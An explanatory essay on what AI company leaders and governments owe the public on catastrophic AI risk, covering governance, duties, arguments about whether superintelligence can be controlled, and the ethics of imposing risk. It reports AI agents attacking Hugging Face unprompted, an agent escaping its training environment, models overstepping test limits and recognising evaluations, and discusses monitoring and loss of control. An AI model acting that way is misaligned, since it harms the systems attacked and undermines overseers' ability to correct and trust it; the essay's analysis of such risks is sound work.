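# What AI company leaders and governments owe the public on catastrophic AI risk, and what they can ensure

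## Who decides about dangerous AI, and what they are asked to do

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI, through misuse or its own behaviour, causes harm too large for a society to absorb, up to human extinction. Most of the work that creates this risk happens at a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 they include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind. The governments of the countries where they operate have legal authority over them, and almost everyone else would bear the harm without having had a say.

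In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and they kept building it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm "could have caused catastrophic damage", and he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined him that weekend in calling for restraint, Reuters reported in *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026).

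Six weeks later Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that warning alongside Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) led with that statement. In the same post, Altman and Brockman also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

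A person can consistently think that a technology is dangerous and that it is less dangerous in careful hands. Amodei gives roughly that reason for building AI, saying that not building it would forgo the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Whether or not the reason is good, a company that has told its investors in writing that its line of work might end humanity cannot later claim that nobody foresaw the danger. Umoh argues in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

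Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. A model can be capable enough to understand what people want and still pursue something else. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their interests. This could happen without anything that looks like a rebellion, for example through agents like those described by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, which earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Some researchers argue that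 no method could reliably keep a superintelligence under control.

### From training to release

The developer of a frontier model contracts for chips, data centres and electricity long before training begins. In pretraining, software feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that data well. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. In post-training, engineers adjust the weights further, using examples of good answers, ratings of the model's own answers, and tasks with results that a computer can check. Much of the alignment work happens at this stage. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. The company's staff also start using the model, often before any customer does. Release comes last, usually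 as a service that runs on computers the company controls and that the company can withdraw. Some developers publish the weights, which they cannot recall once others have downloaded them.

Someone can say no at any of these steps, and there were several examples in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security around its weights, according to the announcement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped the closed environment in which it was training, according to Constantin. Anthropic also temporarily ruled out one internal use of new frontier models, saying it would wait 14 days before using any new one to improve later models,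 as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

A good part of the danger from an AI model comes before its release. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model in internal use could undermine that work or damage the training of its successors. A rule that applies only at release does not cover these risks. Stopping also gets harder as development proceeds, because after pretraining the company has an expensive finished product that its staff would like to use. It also has weights that could be stolen, a risk it would have avoided by stopping before pretraining.

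### Who holds which power

Inside the company, the chief executive has the most direct control. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explained in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit parent appoints and removes the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware law requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake elects the majority of Anthropic's directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to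 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). None of this establishes who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving that decision to Anthropic's board.

Staff and investors have less formal power but sometimes more influence in practice. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought him back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in a safety stop. Employees can also refuse work, resign or speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.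 Investors can withhold money, but this threat is weak when a company doesn't need more. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, against commitments of roughly $800 billion to buy computing power. An investor who disliked a decision could therefore do little about it this year, but could do more later as those commitments come due.

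Chip makers and cloud companies could stop a developer before pretraining begins by refusing to supply computing power. Anthropic told investors that it may be unable to train competitive models without adequate computing power, as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A supplier that refused would lose a very large customer, so this power may matter mainly when a government directs its use, for instance through export controls on chips.

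Legislators can bind every company in their territory at once, which nobody inside a company can do. Regulators and law officers apply those laws and occasionally negotiate further commitments. For example, the power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release comes from a memorandum that the company signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in 2025. Heads of government direct the executive branch and speak to other states. President Trump used this power against a company's restrictions in February 2026, when he told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On safety, he has preferred promises from companies. In September, company executives signed an accord at the White House that *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*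 (Görgen, 2026) described as "morally binding", with no public authority to impose sanctions.

### Three senses of "responsible"

People who argue about AI company leaders and governments use "responsible" in three senses and often switch between them. In a hypothetical case, a company owns a dam above a town, and a public inspector has the power to order the reservoir lowered. An engineer reports a crack in the spillway. The owner keeps the reservoir full, the inspector files the report without acting on it, and the dam gives way in the spring.

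The owner is responsible in the sense of having caused the flood, since the town would have stayed dry if the reservoir had been low. The inspector never touched the dam. But both were responsible in a second sense, because before the flood the owner had a duty to keep the dam sound and the inspector had a duty to act on the report. Afterwards both may be responsible in a third sense, that of being answerable. They may have to explain themselves to an inquiry, pay damages, lose their posts or stand trial. Someone can easily be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. If the spring is dry and the dam holds, the owner has caused no harm and faces no victims, but has still breached a duty. A firm that bought the dam the day before the flood may have to pay for damage it did nothing to cause.

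A legislator who passes no AI law plays little causal part in any disaster but may have a large duty to prevent it. AI companies describe their own duties in generous terms. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which says the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a fiduciary being someone bound to put another's interests before their own. Holding companies to account is harder. Courts and damages work when the defendant can pay and the victims survive to sue, and Anthropic itself warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After an extinction, nobody would be left to hold an inquiry. Protection from the worst outcomes therefore depends almost entirely on giving companies duties in advance and making them answer for those duties before a disaster happens.

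### What a duty can demand

To ensure an outcome is to make it very likely by one's own means, whatever others do. To influence it is only to shift the odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that five companies are building advanced AI and that each has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company drops out and the other four carry on exactly as before, the figure falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, about 7.8%. The company that left has influenced the world's risk and has not ensured the world's safety. What it has come close to ensuring is something narrower, that no model it would have gone on to train causes the catastrophe. (Even the modest gain for the world depends on the other four carrying on as before. They might speed up, or they might take the departure as a reason to slow down.)

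Much disagreement about AI policy is about what companies and governments can each ensure. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small", and his "we" includes both the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. If that is right, no single company or government can ensure a safe outcome.

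According to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually associate with Immanuel Kant, a person has a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. The owner of the dam does not owe the town a structure that would withstand every conceivable flood if no engineer could build one. Likewise, if no company can ensure that the world avoids an AI catastrophe, no company has a duty to ensure it.

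That conclusion is correct, but it excuses much less than it seems to. Suppose a company must not expose the public to more than some level of risk, and it cannot build superintelligence without exceeding that level. It can still comply by not building. "Ought implies can" would release the company altogether only if it were also unable to stop, and Amodei does not say that of Anthropic. He wrote that if he ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

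In the same sentence he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible". The two remarks are consistent if "infeasible" refers to a stop by the whole field, which Anthropic cannot bring about alone, and the promise concerns Anthropic's own work, which it can end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used "can't" in another sense in September, when he said, as Axios reported, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Congress could ban large training runs in the United States. Bessent's point was that the drawbacks would be too great. He may be right, but people can dispute that with evidence and weigh the drawbacks against the danger, which would be pointless if a pause were truly impossible.

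Sometimes an agent causes its own inability to act. Suppose the owner of a dam sold the machinery that opens the gates to pay a debt. When the flood comes, the owner really cannot lower the water, but few people would accept that as an excuse, because the owner had an earlier duty to keep the gates working and could have met it. Frontier developers are taking on financial commitments that could have a similar effect. A company with $800 billion of computing power on order has to keep selling better models to pay for it, and each further contract makes stopping more expensive. If its leaders may one day have a duty to stop, they have a duty now to avoid commitments that would leave them unable to.

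## What it means to say that AI cannot be controlled

Whether a company has a duty not to build superintelligence depends partly on whether anyone could control the result. People who say that nobody could may mean any of four things:

- No general method can prove, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe.
- Nobody could ever control a superintelligence, whatever methods they used.
- Nobody could control one with present methods.
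- Nobody will work out how to control one in the time that a race between developers allows.

A mathematician can establish the claim about proof without examining any AI system, while the claim about the race could be true this year and false after a long slowdown. People commonly use "uncontrollable" for all four claims. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, wrote that OpenAI's leaders saw AI speeding into a "scary, uncontrollable phase", a phrase that could mean any of the four.

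"Impossible" is also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, once noted that the word can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or just mean "I can't see any way to do that". He added that he had only ever used it in the second sense. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, quotes the remark in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and sets out to prove that controlling AI is impossible in the first sense.

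### No perfect safety checker

The best-known mathematical argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose such a program, Halt, did exist. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halt on Contrary's own code, then runs forever if Halt returns "stops" and stops if Halt returns "runs forever". Halt is wrong about Contrary either way, so Halt cannot exist.

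Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned this into a result about safety:

1. Suppose there is a function Harm(R, D) that always finishes and correctly returns whether running program R on input D will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can affect nobody, and then runs a routine that harms people.
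4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. So Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) is true exactly when T stops on I.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm cannot exist.

To get from here to superintelligence they add an assumption, that such a machine could simulate any program at all and that the world could present it with any input. Checking the machine would then mean checking arbitrary programs. (The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had proved a more general result in 1953, which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.)

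The proof is sound, but it concerns a single method that works on all programs, while a developer needs to know about one program, which it may have designed to be easy to check. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. They also rejected the added assumption, because engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets a specification, works only for restricted programs such as those used in train scheduling, and in their view a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be so restricted.

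*The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes the resulting choice between limiting what programs can express and giving up on a complete check of their behaviour. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) favour limits. They argue that developers could build AI systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, so that alignment would be a property of the design. Frontier developers instead train the weights first and test the behaviour afterwards.

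The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that blocks every program it cannot prove harmless. Such a checker would let no harmful program through, though it would also block many harmless ones. It could block HaltHarm, which plainly contains a routine for harming people. Whether anything as useful as a frontier model could ever pass is an open question that computability theory does not settle.

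The theorem also does not exclude a very high probability of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the best case is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that people use smartphones every day without a proof that launching an app won't start a nuclear war. But the Max Planck Society, where two of them worked, announced the paper under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a much stronger claim than they proved.

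Nobody has written down exactly what counts as harming humans, and this is probably a bigger obstacle to making a real system safe than the halting problem. The proof assumes that such a definition exists, and without one, even a developer with a perfect checker would not know what to check for.

### Whether anyone could ever control a superintelligence

Yampolskiy defends the larger claim by distinguishing four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it calculates that a workout would do them good. From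 explicit to delegated control, people gain protection from their own bad orders but lose their say over what the AI does. He concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both", and that AI can at best be made safer, never fully safe.

His formal proof against explicit control is weak. He imagines giving an AI the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order. But no soldier could follow that order either, and that doesn't make armies uncontrollable. The paradox shows that some orders are contradictory, not whether an AI would follow sensible ones or allow someone to switch it off.

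Yampolskiy's better argument is that control would have to last forever. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine" that must never slip up, however capable the AI becomes and whoever tampers with it. Suppose people have a 0.1% chance each year of losing control for good. The chance that they still have control after 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if the yearly risk never changes, losing control eventually becomes nearly certain. If the yearly risk instead halves every ten years, the total risk over all future time stays below 2%. So the argument depends on whether the risk falls as people gain experience or rises as AI becomes more capable. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, which is plausible, but he hasn't proved it. In a passage he himself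 quotes, Yudkowsky writes that a real impossibility proof would have to show that no AI could modify itself many times while keeping its cumulative chance of failure low.

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (Yampolskiy and Hunt, 2023) also argues that to control an AI, people would have to explain its choices, predict them and verify both the explanations and the predictions, and that anyone who could predict a superintelligence would need to be equally intelligent. Control requires less than this. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong engine's moves but can be sure that it will not make an illegal one, because the surrounding software rejects illegal moves. AI agents are harder to control this way because no comparable rulebook covers everything they might do on the internet, and they may be able to alter the software that enforces the rules.

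Hunt and Yampolskiy say merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. Hunt raised this with Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI, for the Scientific American article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Leike answered that nothing in the real world is perfect and that there is only "good enough" and "not good enough". His answer seems right for every other technology, but it leaves open who decides what is good enough. Yampolskiy told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence but does not object to narrow systems, such as those that help cure particular diseases.

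The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made a more careful case in *Control Inversion*. Clark (2025) brought the paper to a wider audience that November in *Import AI 435*. The paper's summary, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, lists five properties of meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, keep its behaviour within set boundaries, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

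Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not fully control a superintelligence. The first is that control would pit them against something faster and more strategic than they are, and they would eventually lose. The second applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned. He imagines a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than the executive does, so that it goes through nearly a year for every week the executive works. The executive can still sign off on decisions, but the company made them long ago. The third is that competition and the savings from delegation push developers to loosen whatever controls they have.

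The adversarial argument assumes that the AI's aims conflict with ours, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it is an open research question whether developers can make a system accept correction when it is capable enough to resist. The slow executive argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a conflict. Part of the answer is that people don't have to approve every decision to have control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three requirements for control: enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable means of stopping the activity. Limited permissions and automated monitoring can help meet these requirements without a person reviewing each step. But if people rely on other AI systems for the monitoring, they need some reason to trust those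 systems too.

Aguirre accepts that developers might in theory reach controlled superintelligence by gradually expanding the capabilities of formally verified systems, although this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he calls the superhuman general AI that companies are now pursuing "inherently uncontrollable", but he also writes that humanity might one day choose to build more sovereign systems, once it understands how to do so safely. Until then, he wants companies to build tools that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

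These arguments give strong reasons to expect control to be very difficult, so whoever proposes to build a superintelligence bears the burden of proof. Neither the arguments nor the theorem establishes that control is impossible in principle.

### Whether present methods could do it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are often grouped with Yampolskiy, but their central claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques and understanding like today's, which is a conditional prediction. In an earlier passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that it should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice" to give an AI chosen preferences that stay stable as it improves itself.

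Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot tell which goals a frontier model has from its behaviour alone. Developers train the model rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and training selects only for good behaviour on the training tasks, which many different internal goals could produce. Similarly, two employees, one devoted to the work and one waiting for a chance to steal, might have identical records for years. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference would appear once the AI had enough power to act on unintended goals, and people would then get no second attempt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that their wider school of thought also believes that activating a superintelligence before solving alignment would be irreversible.

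Evidence from 2026 gives some support to the worry about hidden differences, though it comes from systems well short of superintelligence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, 2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas raised its test score but brought no improvement in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked well, cutting its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Newer models also behave better on some measures. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped the limits of a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

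In December, however, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious admission because Anthropic's safety case depends partly on that training, and nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet, least of all on situations that only a much more capable model could bring about.

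Monitoring is also harder when a model may suspect that it is being tested, because its good conduct is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In October, METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with Anthropic that the current risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

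This evidence makes it hard to defend relying on present methods to control a superintelligence, but it falls well short of showing that everyone would die. Yudkowsky and Soares reach that conclusion by adding further assumptions to the unreliability of training, mainly that an AI's unintended goals would be incompatible with human survival and that a superintelligence could overcome all resistance. Both assumptions may be true, but the tests of 2026 are not evidence for either.

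### Whether there is enough time

Some people think the main obstacle is too little time. In another remark that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky said that "if we had 200 years to work on this problem" and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, observed that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is. Even a decade, which would be reasonable for a research programme in most fields, is a very long time in a race among companies that release new models every few months.

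Aguirre takes a similar position in his summary, arguing that even if control is attainable in principle, developers are far closer to building superintelligence than to building the means to control it. *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* likewise distinguishes Yudkowsky's pessimism, which it attributes to hard safety problems and rapid progress in AI, from the view of the systems theorist Forrest Landry that AI safety is logically impossible.

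If learning to control superintelligence would take fifteen years and building it would take five, people could close the gap by slowing development, speeding up safety research, or both. Many developers hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Yampolskiy objects that this postpones the problem until the systems that need controlling already exist. The hope has some merit, but models that speed up safety research also speed up work on more capable models. Whether this gains any time depends on which kind of work developers assign to the models, and competition favours capabilities work.

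Unlike the other obstacles, the schedule is something people set. Frontier developers decide when to train their next models. A developer that cites the shortage of time as a reason for fear therefore helps cause that shortage, even if it cannot end the race by itself.

### Risk as a matter of choice

Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they choose, or are required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes that AI can be built safely, but that the world must now slow down enough to do it.

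The risk surely depends on choices, which is a useful correction to anyone who treats a personal estimate of extinction as fixed, but that does not establish how low the risk can go. A driver can make crossing a frozen lake safer by going slowly and opening the windows, but the ice may still be too thin. Amodei's argument also requires that careful developers can reduce the risk enough, and he supports this more with his own judgement than with any demonstration. The risk also depends on his competitors' choices.

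Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of the picture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to be transformative, like electricity or the internet, but over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it. They argue that people can deny AI systems the power to affect the world even as the systems grow more capable. They see many forms of control between full autonomy and human approval of every step. Engineers already give software only the permissions it needs, audit and monitor it, and install circuit breakers that cut it off. On this view, making a model's intentions trustworthy is one defence among many, and society should put much of its effort into resilience, so that it can absorb failures.

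Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power still holds after the past eighteen months of rapid progress, because a model that proves a great theorem does not gain control of any money by doing so. Their expectation of slow adoption looks weaker where the risk is greatest, because frontier developers adopt their own technology almost at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September and speeds up the development of the next model. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened before any cautious customer could have refused to use the agents. Ordinary safety engineering could still have prevented it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but only if developers apply that engineering well before release.

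### Whether people should keep control

One could also argue that an AI may be worth building even if nobody could control it. Parents cannot control their adult children but may still have good reason to trust them. If people could make an AI that was reliably wise and kind, perhaps it would not matter whether they could overrule it. *What Success Might Look Like* sketches a good future of this kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer force it to do anything.

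This became a public quarrel in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believed humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that if AI proves better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, keeping it from taking charge would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Mills cited a February interview in which Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. She also reported him saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

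Other AI leaders objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it was extremely common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not all of those who expected it welcomed the prospect.

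Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of adopting slogans about human control while building much the same products, a complaint that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

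Amodei's distinction is real, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a society could hand over its government one completed task at a time. It may be more useful to ask whether people can take a task back. If self-driving cars start to crash, a regulator can order them off the road, and people still know how to drive. If AI systems had run the power grid, the hospitals and the courts for twenty years, a government might still have the legal right to switch them off but be unable to do so without intolerable harm.

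The case for trusting AI also needs more evidence than its supporters sometimes acknowledge. People who can still correct an AI can recover from misjudging its character. Before they give up that ability, they would need to know that the AI is trustworthy and will remain so in untested circumstances, which present alignment methods cannot establish. Even if those methods could, most people would have had no say in the decision. A company that prepared a handover without public consent would have wronged people even if the handover went well.

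### The duties that follow

Each claim about control, if true, supports a different duty, and a company can carry out some of these duties without anyone else's help.

| Claim | Duty it would support | Can one company comply alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No general proof of safety is possible | Keep the risk tolerable, since nobody can reduce it to zero | For its own models |
| No superintelligence could ever be controlled | Never build one, unless people could justifiably trust an AI beyond their control | Yes, though others may still build one |
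| Present methods cannot control one | Wait until better methods exist and have passed demanding tests | Yes, though others may not wait |
| Nobody will learn how in the time a race allows | End the race | No, it needs rivals or governments |

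## How much risk one party may impose on everyone

Nobody can reduce the risk from advanced AI to zero, so a duty to keep it tolerable has to specify how much is tolerable. The answer depends partly on who bears the risk. A mountaineer takes a risk, while a factory that releases fumes over a town imposes one on people who may die of a decision they had no part in. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that any moral analysis has to start from this difference, since risks do not simply exist; people take, run or impose them. The staff of a frontier developer take a risk with their own lives and impose the same risk on about 8.2 billion others.

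### What knowing the danger adds

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Almost any passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, but notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people who would bear the risk.

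If the driver had jumped without asking, most people would call it reckless. A person is reckless, roughly as criminal law uses the word, if they know their conduct carries a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. Someone who should have noticed the danger but did not is only negligent. Even if the crash is the same, the reckless driver knew the passengers might die and could have braked. Telling the passengers about the danger is no defence unless they can get out. Similarly, an AI executive's public warnings do not excuse the executive's conduct unless they help others to intervene or change what the company does.

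If executives also have a duty to investigate, this doesn't reward them for keeping quiet or choosing not to find out. A company that declines to test for a danger it has reason to suspect is hardly better than one that tests and ignores the result.

But people are reckless only if the risk they knowingly take is also unjustified. A surgeon knows that an operation may kill the patient, but isn't reckless if the likely benefit justifies the risk. A superintelligence might do far more good than saving five minutes, which could help justify the risk of building it.

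### Adding up lives

One way to weigh AI's benefits against its risks is by expected value, which multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1% risk of extinction among 8.2 billion people comes to 82 million expected deaths. The calculation also counts the deaths that AI might prevent. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year.

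Suppose that a superintelligence would immediately prevent all those deaths, and that safety researchers could use a year's delay to lower the risk of extinction. The delay costs 60 million lives. It saves 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the reduction in risk. The two sides balance when the risk falls by 60 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points. The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

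| Assumption | Lives a year's delay costs | Lives at stake | Fall in risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 60 million | 8.2 billion | 0.73 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a quarter of deaths | 15 million | 8.2 billion | 0.18 percentage points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 8.2 billion | 0.07 percentage points |
| AI would prevent every death, and future people count | 60 million | 10¹⁶ | 0.0000006 percentage points |

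The 10¹⁶ in the last row is Bostrom's earlier estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future, which Häggström calls conservative. If those people count, almost any useful delay is worth having. Häggström has nevertheless come to think that arguments about the distant future are a detour when the people in danger include everyone now alive. On the top row's figures alone, an executive who puts the risk at 10% and thinks another year of safety work would cut it by a tenth should want that year, even if AI would cure everything on the day it arrived.

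This arithmetic is crude because it leaves out wealth, suffering and the ages of those who die. It also assumes that the delay applies to everyone, so it doesn't show what one company would gain by waiting while its rivals carry on. Hansson also objects to the method itself. Expected value works well for seat belts because chance variation evens out over a large number of accidents, so a rule that lowers expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300 will save about 100 people a year. A 1% risk of extinction has an expected toll of 82 million deaths, but the actual toll would be either zero or 8.2 billion.

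Hansson also objects that adding up expected deaths ignores whose lives are at risk. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas over 10,000 neighbours, each of whom then has a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, so minimising expected deaths means sending him in. A rational manager might still refuse to do that to one person. Adding up gains and losses has the same problem when a company's investors get much of the gain from a project and strangers bear most of the danger.

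### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for becoming much richer. He supposes that each year advanced AI runs, it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He also assumes that society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains.

When to stop depends on how much people value their lives. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this multiple is lower than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the multiple rises from 6, and the time to stop is when it reaches 10.

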